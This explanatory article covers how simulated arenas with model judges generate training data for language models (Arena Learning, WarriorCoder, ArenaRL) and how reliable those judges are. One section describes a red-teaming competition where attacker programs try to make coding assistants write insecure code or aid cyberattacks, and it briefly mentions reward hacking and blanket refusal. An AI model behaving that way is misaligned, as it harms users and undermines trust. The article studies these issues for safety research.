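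GPT-4 had finished the ranking before Starling's training began. The data therefore couldn't adapt to what Starling did badly as it learned.

### Arena Learning: prompts, opponents and judge

*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated arena that does adapt. The researchers, from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, alternate between battles and training, so each new version of the target model battles again and its latest defeats supply the next training examples. They say the method was pivotal to Microsoft's WizardLM-2 models.

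They collected prompts from public datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million arena conversations without votes. They removed toxic conversations, very short prompts, duplicates and anything not in English. They also removed the prompts closest in meaning to those in several tests, so that the target model wouldn't train on questions like the ones used to test it. They split the remaining 276,000 prompts at random into nine parts of about 30,000, called D1 to D9. Training has three rounds with three methods each, and each method uses a new part in each round, so the target model always battles on prompts it hasn't trained on.

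The main target model was Mistral-7B, a small open model that could only continue text. To get a first version that could hold a conversation, the researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared. They called this starting set D0.

The target model's three opponents were Command R+ from Cohere, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from Alibaba and OpenChat-3.5. The first two are many times larger than the target, while OpenChat-3.5 is built on Mistral-7B, as the target is. All four models answered every prompt.

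The judge is Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the researchers could run themselves instead of paying for millions of calls to GPT-4. It reads the conversation so far, the latest request and two answers. The NeurIPS version of *WizardArena*, by Luo, Sun and colleagues, prints the judge's instructions. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, write an explanation, and then score each answer from 1 to 10. Because a model judge may favour whichever answer comes first, it scores every pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

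### One request through every stage

In the real procedure, each prompt belongs to one part, so it is used in only one training method. To compare the methods, suppose the request for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs were in D1, D2 and D3. The scores below are invented.

**Supervised fine-tuning (D1).** The first version of the target model gives five vague tips. It loses to Command R+ by 5 to 8 when the judge sees the answers in one order and by 4 to 8 in the other. Luo and colleagues don't specify how they combined the two results, but a simple average gives 4.5 to 8, a loss of 3.5 points. The target model also loses to Qwen1.5 by 2.5 points and to OpenChat by 1.

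In this round, a defeat counts only if the margin is above 3. The defeat by Command R+ qualifies, so the request and Command R+'s answer become an SFT example. The researchers discard the target model's own answer, which was needed only to reveal a weakness. The numbers of examples they report imply that each prompt supplies at most one.

**DPO (D2).** After fine-tuning on these examples and the original 10,000 conversations, the target model meets the request again and writes better tips. This time the judge's verdicts on the opponents' battles with each other matter too:

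| Battle | Average scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ against OpenChat | 8.5 to 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Command R+ against target model | 8.5 to 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 against OpenChat | 8.0 to 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 against target model | 7.5 to 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Target model against OpenChat | 7.0 to 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Command R+ against Qwen1.5 | 8.0 to 7.5 | 0.5 |

The same answer can get different scores in different battles, because the judge reads it next to a different rival answer each time. With the DPO threshold of 2, three of the six battles could supply a preference pair. The researchers kept fewer than 20,000 pairs from about 30,000 prompts, which suggests that they again took at most one pair per prompt. If they took the pair with the widest score gap, Command R+'s answer would be "chosen" and OpenChat's "rejected", and the target model would learn from a battle it wasn't in.

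**PPO (D3).** The DPO-trained model then battles the other models on the prompts in D3. Suppose one of the five tips in its answer now repeats another, and it loses to Qwen1.5 by 8.5 to 5.5, the widest gap in this round. The resulting preference pair is used to train a reward model, which the researchers also build from Mistral-7B. PPO then needs only the prompt, because the target model writes a new answer for the reward model to score.

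The request would therefore leave these rows in the training files:

| Training step | Prompt | Answer or answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The request | Command R+'s answer |
| DPO | The request | Chosen: Command R+'s; rejected: OpenChat's |
| Reward model | The request | Chosen: Qwen1.5's; rejected: the target model's |
| PPO | The request | None; the target model writes a new one |

The judge's scores determine which answers go into these rows, but the rows don't include the scores, so DPO makes no distinction between a 3-point win and a 6-point win. PPO can also use prompts whose battles were too close to supply a pair. In the conference version, the reward models trained on 57,300 pairs in total, while PPO ran on all 90,000 prompts from three parts.

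After PPO, the researchers rank the versions of the target model in a separate simulated arena with 2,000 test prompts. Half of these cover a wide range of topics, and the other half are the prompts GPT-4 rated most difficult in a larger sample. The second round starts from the best version and uses D4 to D6, and the third round uses D7 to D9. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which supplies the training labels, also judges the test battles and so determines which version continues.

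The training files grow as the rounds go on. In round three, for example, SFT uses the original conversations plus the examples selected from D1, D4 and D7. Hugging Face's *Improving performance with Arena Learning in post training* describes an attempt to reproduce the data selection and provides the scripts.

### What the threshold does

Unlike an arena vote, a judge's scores give a margin, so the developer can train the target model only on battles it clearly lost. If swapping the order of two answers can move a score by a point, a one-point defeat may reflect only that order. And if an opponent's answer is only slightly better, the target model learns little from copying it.

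A higher threshold leaves fewer examples. In the first SFT round, a threshold of 0 kept all 30,000 prompts and a threshold of 3 kept 14,600. Luo and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 and chose 3 for SFT and 2 for DPO because those produced the highest-rated models. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the target model had already improved before the battles that produced the DPO data, so large gaps had become rarer.

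The threshold is based on how far the target model's score falls below the winner's, not on how good the winning answer is. If the target model loses 6 to 2, the winning answer becomes a training example even though the judge considered it mediocre, while an excellent answer that wins 9 to 7 is left out. A developer could exclude mediocre winners by also requiring a minimum score.

### Why the data shrinks and becomes harder

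Each successive round of battles supplied fewer SFT examples, and their prompts were harder. The average difficulty of all the prompts is 4.7, probably on the ten-point scale that GPT-4 used for the test prompts.

| Round | Threshold | SFT examples selected | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14,600 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 11,300 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7,800 | 7.4 |

Suppose the request for five suggestions came up again in D4, after the target model had learned to give specific tips. The model now loses to Command R+ by only half a point, so the request no longer produces an example. A request to find a timing error in an 80-line program still produces one, because the target model loses that battle by 2 points. Easy requests drop out as the target model catches up on them, so difficult ones make up a growing share of the selected examples. Luo and colleagues saw this pattern across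 topics, with the number of selected examples falling quickly for writing and extracting information, and more slowly for mathematics, reasoning and code.

The researchers lowered the threshold after the first round, so the training data included narrower defeats. Without this change, the number of examples would have fallen faster. The threshold stayed the same between the second and third rounds, and the number fell by 31%.

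The shrinking file also shows a limit of the method. SFT can teach the target model only what at least one opponent does better, so the arena yields fewer and fewer examples as the target model approaches its opponents in quality. The developer then needs stronger opponents. For a larger target model, built from Mixtral-8x22B, the researchers used GPT-4o, an earlier GPT-4 and WizardLM-2.

Even with the weaker set of opponents, SFT mostly trains the model to copy bigger models. Command R+ and Qwen1.5 supplied 88% of the selected answers over the three rounds. OpenChat-3.5, the small opponent, supplied 15% in the first round and 9% in the third.

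The number of DPO pairs fell much less, from 19,300 in the first round (18,100 elsewhere in the paper) to 16,800 in the third. This is probably because the opponents never change. Command R+ beats OpenChat about as often however much the target model improves, so those battles keep supplying pairs.

In the first round of the conference version, which used slightly different settings, the target model wrote the chosen answer in 1,600 of 20,400 pairs and the rejected answer in 8,500. The other half of the pairs contained only opponents' answers. By the third round, such pairs made up 62% of the total, and OpenChat had written 64% of all the rejected answers.

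This weakens one advantage of putting the target model into the arena. In most experiments with DPO, training a model on its own answers works better, but here a growing share of the pairs taught the target model to avoid OpenChat's mistakes. Keeping only the pairs from the target model's own battles would correct this, but it would discard more than half the data in the later rounds.

### The cost of adding opponents

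If every pair among n models is compared, each prompt produces n(n − 1)/2 battles. A target model and three opponents produce 6 battles per prompt, and a target model and nine opponents produce 45. The number of answers per prompt rises only from 4 to 10, in proportion to the number of models, while the number of battles grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Since the judge reads each pair of answers twice, four models and 30,000 prompts require 360,000 judgments.

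Luo and colleagues estimated that sixteen GPUs could simulate a million battles in nine days, with three days for writing the answers and six for judging them. That is about 40 times faster than Arena, which took about a year to collect a million votes. Each extra opponent increases the share of time spent on judging, so the researchers settled on three opponents as a compromise.

A developer who wants only SFT data could skip the battles between opponents, because only the target model's defeats matter. The number of battles would then grow in proportion to the number of opponents. Luo and colleagues got better results when all the models battled one another, perhaps because the extra battles help identify the best of several winning answers. NVIDIA's method also avoids comparing every pair, because it compares each answer only with its two neighbours.

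### WarriorCoder: the competitors write the prompts

Arena Learning still needs a large collection of prompts. *WarriorCoder* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement for a model that writes code. Five open models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, take turns competing, judging and writing the questions. The target model, DeepSeekCoder-Base-6.7B, doesn't compete and is trained only on the winners' answers.

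To get a prompt, the researchers give one of the five models the beginning of a conversation about Python, cut off just before the user's message. A language model continues the text it receives, so it writes a plausible user request, which probably resembles requests from its training. They repeat this with nine settings that vary how random the output is. They then remove duplicates, have the judges rate each request's clarity and difficulty from 1 to 10, discard those below 6, and select a varied subset of the rest.

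The model that supplied the request is the attacker, and another model is the defender. Both answer, and the other three models vote on which answer is more correct and helpful. Feng and colleagues did not want to rely on three votes alone, because a weak model can win by luck or through a bias of the judges. They therefore combined the votes with an Elo rating, which they updated after every battle. For one pair of models, the formula is:

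score of A's answer = 0.7 × P(A beats B) + 0.3 × (share of votes for A)

P(A beats B) is calculated from the two models' ratings, using the same formula as Arena. Suppose A is rated 100 points below B, which gives it an expected 0.36 chance of winning, but two of the three judges prefer A's answer. A's answer scores 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.45, and B's scores 0.55. B's answer wins, and the target model learns to imitate it, even though most of the judges preferred A's. If all three judges had voted for A, its answer would have won by 0.55 to 0.45.

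Feng and colleagues explain the weight of 0.7 by saying that they need the rating only when the judges disagree. But under their formula, if A is rated more than about 160 points below B, B's answer wins even when all three judges vote for A. This keeps lucky wins out of the data, but it also discards some deserved ones, such as a weaker model's excellent answer on its own speciality. Averages can help correct individual verdicts, as CHARM showed by using Arena scores to correct a reward model. But each training example is a single answer, which may be better or worse than its model's average.

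After 70,000 rounds of battles, the researchers fine-tuned the target model on the highest-scoring answer to each request. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that a computer grades by running the code, and on stricter versions of both. The results for different numbers of competitors show how much the battles may have contributed:

| Test | Before training | Data from 1 model | Data from 2 models | Data from 5 models |
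|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.6% | 75.4% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| HumanEval+ | 39.6% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| MBPP+ | 56.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 64.8% |

A single model has no opponent, so the results with data from one model show the effect of imitation alone. Imitation accounts for 28 of the 33 points gained on HumanEval and about half of the 6 points gained on MBPP. Going from one model to five added between 2 and 5 points on each test. Some of that gain may come from the wider range of requests that five models write rather than from picking the winners.

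WarriorCoder beat MagicoderS-DS, the strongest rival trained from the same base model, by 4 points on HumanEval and half a point on MBPP. Some of MagicoderS-DS's training data came from proprietary models, while WarriorCoder used none. Feng and colleagues checked that the requests differed from those in widely used training sets. This doesn't rule out overlap with the test problems, which one of the five models could have memorised and reproduced.

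*Auto-Arena* (2024) also has a model write the questions and a committee of models pick the winner. Each battle lasts several rounds, and the judges discuss it before deciding. The purpose is to rank models, not train them.

### Adversarial Arena: attackers against defenders

In the designs above, both competitors answer the same request. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) gave them opposite tasks. Amazon invited ten university teams to a competition on the safety of coding assistants. Five teams built attackers, programs that try to get a coding assistant to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The other five started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and built defenders, which had to resist the attacks and remain useful.

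In each of four tournaments, every attacker met every defender in 200 conversations of up to five exchanges, which made 25 match-ups and 5,000 conversations per tournament. Across all four, 19,683 conversations remained after incomplete ones were removed. After each tournament, the teams received the labelled conversations and used them to improve their systems, much as Arena Learning's target model returns to the arena after training.

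In these battles, a program first searched the defender's code for known kinds of security flaw, and the attacker won if it found one. Otherwise, three people with cybersecurity experience decided by majority vote whether the defender had helped with a malicious request. The competition was not a simulated arena in the strict sense, because no model judged the battles.

Even these experts often disagreed. Goyal and colleagues report the individual verdicts for 3,900 conversations. All three experts agreed on 73% of them, mostly conversations in which nothing had gone wrong. Of the 593 attacks that the majority considered successful, one expert dissented on 62%.

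The scoring rules had to prevent both sides from winning in useless ways. An attacker could have repeated one successful trick 200 times, so Amazon multiplied its success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. A defender could have refused every request, so its score also depended on separate tests of usefulness:

defender's score = average defence rate × (usefulness / 100)⁴

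A defender that stopped 80% of attacks and stayed fully useful scored 80. One that stopped 95% but fell to 80 on usefulness scored only 39, because its 95 was multiplied by 0.8 to the fourth power, or 0.41. The usefulness score could not exceed the original model's, so teams had no reason to try to improve on it.

The rules still affected the data. Attackers found it easier to get insecure code than help with an attack, and in the later tournaments most of them focused on insecure code. Goyal and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the success rates for different kinds of attack. With rates of 60% and 0%, the ordinary mean is 30% but the harmonic mean is zero, so an attacker would have to succeed at both.

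To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on conversations in which the defender had behaved well. Training on 9,942 conversations without insecure code raised the share of secure code on one test from 72.6% to 86.0%. In a separate run, training on 13,336 conversations without help for malicious requests raised the share of malicious requests that the model refused from 57.1% to 73.9%. The paper's abstract gives these gains relative to the starting scores, as 18.47% and 29.42%. A refusal test doesn't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests, a problem the usefulness score was meant to prevent among the defenders.

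Goyal and colleagues think the format would work for other faults too. For example, attackers could try to make a model agree with false statements, which would produce data for training models to be less sycophantic. Each new task would need its own way of deciding who won, which was the expensive part of Amazon's competition. The programs held more than 96,000 conversations, including practice runs, but the organisers labelled only the 20,000 from the official tournaments.

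## How much do simulated battles improve a model, and why?

Arena Learning raised the rating of its 7-billion-parameter target model from 871 to 1274 in three rounds of battles and training. Luo and colleagues took these ratings from their own simulated arena, where the model that had chosen the training data also judged the battles. They also tested the target model with other judges and on exams with fixed answers.

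| Test | Who scores it | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arena | Llama-3-70B, the training judge | 871 | 1214 | 1246 | 1274 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 6.41 | 7.74 | 7.98 | 8.16 |
| MMLU | Answer key | 54.4 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 65.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Answer key | 49.2 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 57.1 |

(TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.)

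Of the 403 rating points the model gained, 343 came in the first round. In that round, SFT raised its rating to 1117, DPO to 1187 and PPO to 1214. The starting model had a lot of room to improve, because it was Mistral-7B after training on only 10,000 conversations and had the lowest rating in the comparison.

This simulated arena also produces larger score gaps between models than Arena does. GPT-4o led Mistral-7B-Instruct by 257 points on Arena and by 501 in the simulation, so a gain of 403 points in the simulation might correspond to about 200 on Arena. One likely reason is that a single judge is more consistent than thousands of voters, whose mistakes and differences in taste narrow the gaps.

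In the conference version, which used somewhat different settings, Luo and colleagues report that the model's rating fell at the start of each later round, from 1205 to 1139 after the second round of SFT and from 1246 to 1201 after the third. DPO and PPO then raised it above its level before the drop. The three SFT versions scored 1063, 1139 and 1201, so the new examples did help, but much of the gain overlapped with what DPO and PPO had already achieved.

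### Choosing examples by battle

Arena Learning trains the target model on prompts from battles it clearly lost. To measure how much this selection helps, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on different sets of examples. Training on 10,000 examples chosen by battle gave a rating of 1108, compared with 1072 for 10,000 chosen at random and 1079 for all 30,000.

The random sample therefore produced 201 points, compared with 237 for the selected sample. The 36-point difference is larger than the margins of error, but the model trained on selected examples would win only about 55% of its battles with the model trained on random ones.

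Simpler ways of choosing examples came close to selection by battle. INSTAG, which tags prompts to find the complex ones, gave 1096, and IFD, which estimates how difficult an example is for the model, gave 1091. In the conference version, Luo and colleagues explain that Command R+ wrote the answers for all three methods, so those runs differed only in the choice of prompts. Selection by battle led INSTAG by 11 points and IFD by 14 in that comparison. It led a random sample by 37 points, but they don't specify who wrote the random sample's answers, so some of that larger gap may come from worse answers.

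A second experiment makes selection look more important. Raising the threshold for a clear defeat from 0 to 3 roughly halved the number of SFT examples in the first round but increased the rating from 1047 to 1117. The opponents were the same, so removing the narrow defeats seems to have helped by itself.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile, because training on all 30,000 prompts gave a score of 1079 in one and 1047 in the other. Perhaps the first used the answers that came with the public datasets and the second used the opponents' answers. If so, training on the stronger opponents' answers to every prompt was worse than training on the existing answers, and became better only after the easy prompts were removed.

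### Copying stronger models

Much of the gain could come from distillation (training one model to imitate another's answers), which doesn't require battles. The two large opponents, Command R+ and Qwen1.5-72B, wrote about 29,500 of the 33,700 SFT answers.

If distillation is the main cause, a better opponent should produce a better model. Luo and colleagues tested each opponent alone in the first round of SFT, with the target model starting at 871:

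| Only opponent | Opponent's rating | Target model after SFT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 1045 | 924 | 30% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1321 | 1015 | 32% |
| Command R+ | 1337 | 1028 | 34% |

In each case the target model closed about a third of the gap. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, and a weaker opponent probably also supplied fewer examples, because it had fewer wide-margin wins. Still, the results suggest that the target model would have learned little in this way from an opponent no better than itself.

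The researchers also trained the 7B model with the stronger opponents used for the larger target model, including GPT-4o. Its score after the first round was then 1266 instead of 1214, nearly as high as after three rounds with the original opponents. The stronger opponents gave it an advantage of 47 points after SFT, 45 after DPO and 52 after PPO. Almost all of the advantage therefore came from SFT, in which the model copies answers. The later stages added about 100 points with either set of opponents.

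Neither model trained this way overtook its best teacher. The 7B model finished 63 points below Command R+. The larger target model rose from 889 to 1349, just below all three of its opponents.

Distillation doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the conference version, Luo and colleagues used the same two parts of the data in three ways. SFT on both parts gave a rating of 1124, SFT on one part followed by DPO on the other gave 1198, and SFT followed by PPO gave 1205. During PPO the target model writes its own answers, so it can't be copying an opponent's text. Learning from comparisons apparently added about 80 points over imitation alone. PPO's advantage was smaller on MT-Bench, at 7.29 against 7.15 out of 10. This may be because the reward model for PPO had learned from the same judge that produced the ratings.

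### More opponents

Adding opponents also helped, even weak ones. With Command R+ as the only opponent, the model scored 1028. Adding OpenChat raised the score to 1065, adding Qwen1.5 instead raised it to 1095, and adding both raised it to 1117. Luo and colleagues reached 1159 with a still larger group.

Variety is only one possible reason. With three opponents, at least one is also more likely to write a much better answer than the target model, so the arena finds more clear defeats and can choose among more answers. The researchers don't report how many examples each of these runs produced, so readers can't separate the effect of variety from that of more or better data.

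One run comes closer to isolating the effect of varying the opponents. The researchers split the prompts at random into three parts and had the target model battle a different opponent on each part. Each prompt still had only one opponent, as in the run with Command R+ alone, but the rating was 1046 instead of 1028. Two thirds of the prompts went to opponents weaker than Command R+, so a mixture of opponents seems to help somewhat. The other 71 points came from having all four models battle on every prompt.

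These effects shouldn't be added across experiments. Battles with Command R+ alone gave a score of 1028, 44 points lower than the random sample of 10,000 examples in the selection experiment. Either the two experiments used different answers or amounts of data, or battles with a single strong opponent were worse than no battles at all.

### The judge on both sides

Arena Learning's main evaluation is circular, because a quirk of the judge can influence both the choice of training data and the final score. Suppose the judge favors advice that ends with a short summary. When a prompt asks for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs, answers with a summary win more battles, so the target model learns to add one. If the summaries then help it win 60% of test battles against its earlier version, its rating rises by 70 points, even if people find the two versions equally good.

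The 2,000 test prompts also came from the same public collections as the training prompts, so even without close matches, the target model was trained on the kinds of requests in the test.

Luo and colleagues defend the simulated arena because it ranks existing models almost exactly as Arena does. This agreement is good evidence about models trained in other ways, but weaker evidence about a model trained on this judge's own choices. AlpacaEval also agreed closely with Arena, yet its judge overrated one preference-trained model.

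Arena-Hard and MT-Bench normally use GPT-4 as the judge, so they avoid the most direct form of the problem. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the Arena-Hard scores in the table correspond to gains of about 261, 64 and 44 rating points over the three rounds, compared with 343, 32 and 28 in the simulated arena. The first round again accounts for most of the improvement, and the later gains look no smaller with a different judge. But GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B rank models in nearly the same order, so they may share some preferences, and a model trained to score well with one may also score well with the other.

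MMLU and TruthfulQA have fixed answers, so the model's gains on them don't depend on any judge's taste, but much of the rise probably reflects its weak start. OpenChat-3.5 and Starling-LM-7B-Beta, two other assistants descended from Mistral-7B, scored 65.0 and 65.1 on MMLU without Arena Learning, while the target model scored 65.7 after three rounds. Its average over four fixed-answer tests was 68.1, and Starling's was 67.8. On Arena-Hard, however, the target model scored 31.5 and Starling 23.0. Arena Learning's advantage over other good training from the same base therefore appears mainly in conversation, as judged by a model.

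The GSM8K math word problems are another check, because a program can compare the model's final number with the right answer. In the conference version, the target model's score rose from 25.3% to 43.2% after the first round of SFT, and PPO raised it to 45.6%. Most of the gain therefore came while the model was learning from stronger models' answers.

Luo and colleagues also asked professional annotators to judge the final 7B model on 200 prompts:

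| Opponent | Human judges: wins, ties, losses | Llama-3-70B: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 49, 46, 105 | 55, 39, 106 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 60, 41, 99 | 64, 45, 91 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 147, 21, 32 | 141, 23, 36 |

The annotators were slightly less favourable than the judge in the first two comparisons and slightly more favourable in the third. This is reassuring, because a model that had mainly learned the judge's quirks should have done much worse with people. The annotators didn't judge the starting model, so their verdicts don't measure the improvement directly. But the judge's ratings imply that the starting model would have won about 27% of its battles with OpenChat, while the annotators preferred the final model in 82% of its battles with OpenChat that weren't ties.

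An independent team could test all this by repeating the training and using new human judges. The 2024 attempt published by Hugging Face prepares the data but doesn't train a model.

### Results from coding and security

WarriorCoder's main results avoid the circularity because no model judge graded its tests. Besides the programming problems, Feng and colleagues tested it on CRUXEval, where a model must work out what a short program returns, or which input would produce a given result. WarriorCoder scored 45.4% on the first task and 42.9% on the second, compared with 41.2% and 37.4% for DeepSeek's own assistant of the same size. Only 2.9% of WarriorCoder's training data involved this kind of reasoning, so the gain wasn't limited to the tasks that were most common in training.

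These tests show that the model improved, but not that the battles caused the improvement. Most of the gain on HumanEval came from copying a single model, without any opponent. The missing comparison is a run that keeps all five source models but trains on a random model's answer to each request instead of the winner's. If that run had done as well, the rest of the gain would have come from using five source models instead of one.

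The gains from Adversarial Arena's data are harder to attribute to copying a much larger model, because the model that Goyal and colleagues trained was almost as large as the defenders whose conversations it learned from. But university teams had improved the defenders between tournaments, so the model was still learning from better-prepared systems. Before-and-after scores also can't show whether the competition helped more than any large set of good security examples would have.

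### Training without a better opponent

The developer of the strongest model can't rely on distillation in the same way. It might still find battles that its model loses and can learn from, because the leading models on Arena are nearly tied and the runner-up may be clearly better at particular tasks. But the closer two models are in quality, the more often the verdict depends on chance or taste. Some companies also forbid rivals to train on their models' answers.

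A model can also compete with itself. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to plan trips and write research reports with search tools. The model writes 16 answers to each request, and a judge ranks them in a tournament. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-ranking answers more likely.

The usual alternative is for the judge to score each answer separately. This works less well as the model improves, because its answers become more alike. Suppose four itineraries score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, but the judge's scores vary by 0.01 when it scores the same text again. The differences between the itineraries may then be nothing but noise. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread. When the spread is tiny, this turns a random difference of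 0.01 into a strong training signal.

ArenaRL ranks the 16 answers with 30 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for all pairs. The model writes one answer with the randomness turned off, and the judge compares the other 15 with it to get a provisional order. A knockout tournament follows, in which the highest-placed answer first meets the lowest, so that two good answers are unlikely to meet early. The final ranks become rewards:

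reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

The tournament gives the winning answer a reward of 1 and the last answer 0, however close they were. With groups of eight answers, a model trained with this tournament won 32.5% of its test comparisons, and one trained by comparing all pairs of answers won 32.9%.

The travel test compared the target model's answers with answers from closed commercial models. The target model won 16.4% of these comparisons both before reinforcement learning and after GRPO, and 41.8% after ArenaRL. Larger groups of answers helped a lot, presumably because a larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good plan. With only two answers per request, the win rate was 20.8%.

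The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair. ArenaRL's judge received the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while GRPO's judge received only the answer. The test also scored the reasoning, so ArenaRL had trained on more of what the test measured.

The evaluation is also partly circular, because Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was one of the two test judges whose average Zhang and colleagues report. If the trained model's win rate had stayed at about 16% under Claude 4 Sonnet, the other judge, it would have had to reach 67% under Qwen3-Max to produce the reported average. The researchers found 73.9% agreement between the model judges and people, which makes a gap that large unlikely but doesn't rule out some inflation of the win rate.

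Two other results depend less on taste. In the research task, the share of requests that the model finished with a valid answer rose from 32% to 99%, while GRPO reduced it to 17%. On real searches for places in Alibaba's map service, which have explicit measures of success, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%.

ArenaRL shows that a model can improve without a stronger opponent in the arena, but stronger models still helped in other ways. Before the tournaments, the model had learned from 2,600 travel examples written by closed models. In one run the researchers skipped this step, and the win rate on one type of travel request still rose from zero to a peak of 71%. However, the judge was always Qwen3-Max, a much more capable model than the one in training, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

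The model could judge its own answers, since recognising a good plan may be easier than writing one. *Semantic Voting* (2025), a paper on self-improvement, warns that models tend to prefer their own answers, that this makes reward hacking easier, and that weaker models often judge poorly. Self-judging also makes the evaluation completely circular. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one agent wrote 76 corrected answers to train its model, then judged the new version itself on 43 battles it had set aside. It counted 20 wins, 13 losses and 10 ties for the new version. If the two versions were equally good, even an unbiased judge would count at least 20 wins in 33 decided battles about one time in seven.

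Some tasks don't need a judge, because running a program or playing a game decides the winner. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) describes such an arena, in which models write programs that compete in the game BattleSnake. The paper compares training on the model's battles against itself with training on a stronger model's work. In ten tournaments of self-play, only about 40% of the model's rounds ended in a valid submission. Playing the game decides the winner without a stronger model, but it doesn't reveal good moves that neither player has found.

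## Is a model judge accurate enough to label training pairs?

A model judge can rank models much as people do and still often disagree with people about single battles, because a ranking combines thousands of verdicts. This matters for training, where each pair depends on one verdict. Developers of simulated arenas often defend a judge by the ranking it produces. Luo and colleagues, for example, report an average consistency of 98.79% between their simulated arena's ranking and Arena's, and take this as further proof that the judge can label training data. Frick and colleagues compared model judges with voters battle by battle, using the 16,038 Arena votes in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The judges chose the same answer as the voter only 63% to 69% of the time.

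### What the 98.79% measures

The figure is the average of three others. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Luo and colleagues had Arena scores for 23 models. No model moved by more than two places, so Σd² was only 15.5 and ρ was 0.9923.

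Another of the three figures, 99.11%, covers the pairs of models that Arena confidently separates. A pair scores 1 if the simulated arena confidently puts the two models in the same order, −1 if it confidently reverses them, and 0 if its margins of error are too wide to tell. The remaining figure, 98.02%, is the share of model pairs that the simulated arena separates beyond its margins of error, and calculating it involves no comparison with people. None of the three figures measures whether the judge agreed with a voter about a particular pair of answers.

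By the same average, Arena-Hard scored 87.88% and MT-Bench 42.95%, which put them 10.91 and 55.84 points behind the simulated arena. (The paper's introduction gives smaller gaps, 8.58 and 35.23 points, which don't match its results table.) MT-Bench probably scored so low because it has only 160 questions, which could separate only 23% of the model pairs.

The 23 models were also fairly easy to rank, since their Arena scores ranged from 1009 (Mistral-7B-Instruct) to 1266 (GPT-4o). For PPE, Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular models that had done well on Arena. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the successor to Arena Learning's judge, ranked these with a correlation of 0.86 or 0.87, depending on its instructions, and agreed with 65% or 64% of the individual votes.

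### How both figures can be right

A judge's random errors, like careless votes, can leave a ranking unchanged. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60% of battles, and a judge reverses a third of their verdicts at random. A keeps wins in 40% of all battles and gains another 13% from B, so it still wins 53%. Over 2,000 battles, the size of Arena Learning's test, the standard error of A's share is only about one percentage point, so A will almost certainly stay ahead. But if these verdicts are used to label training pairs, a third of the pairs will have the answer people liked less marked "chosen".

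Pairs with random errors can still train a model. If people prefer answers with concrete examples by 60% to 40%, the judge's labels still favour them, but only by 53% to 47%. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a developer needs about nine times as many pairs to learn a preference that is a third as strong. Nine times as many human votes would be very expensive, but a simulated arena could supply the extra battles.

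A judge could also rank the models correctly by recognising the better model instead of the better answer. If model A won 60% of the votes, a judge that always chose A's answer would agree with only 60% of the votes but still rank A first. Something like this may happen in Arena Learning, because random reversals of votes should narrow the gaps between models, but the simulated arena nearly doubled them. Such a judge would be useless for labelling on-policy pairs, where the target model wrote both answers.

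### Errors that do not cancel

Errors that all go against the same model can reverse the ranking. Suppose the judge still gets a third of the verdicts wrong, but every error goes against A, perhaps because A writes plainly. A would then win 27% of the battles instead of 60%. More battles would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking, and a model trained on the pairs would learn to avoid plain writing.

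PPE includes an extreme case, a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule agreed with 59.8% of the votes, while the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with 56.6%. But the rule's ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of only 0.34 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.95 for Skywork's, because the rule's errors all favoured models that write long answers.

Model judges share part of this error. In the battles where voters chose the shorter answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 53% of the time at best, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 45%, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing. If the target model's answers are too long, labels from these judges will do little to correct that, however many pairs the developer adds.

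Current judges show the same problem on longer work. *DSArena* had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 pairs of data-analysis reports on which users had already voted. The judges agreed with 66% to 67% of the votes, about the same as GPT-4o on PPE. However, their rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o on PPE. Chance explains some of this, since each model had only about 83 battles. But the judges' choices also differed consistently from the users'. Users picked the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges, and the judges more often favoured the analysis that used more tool calls.

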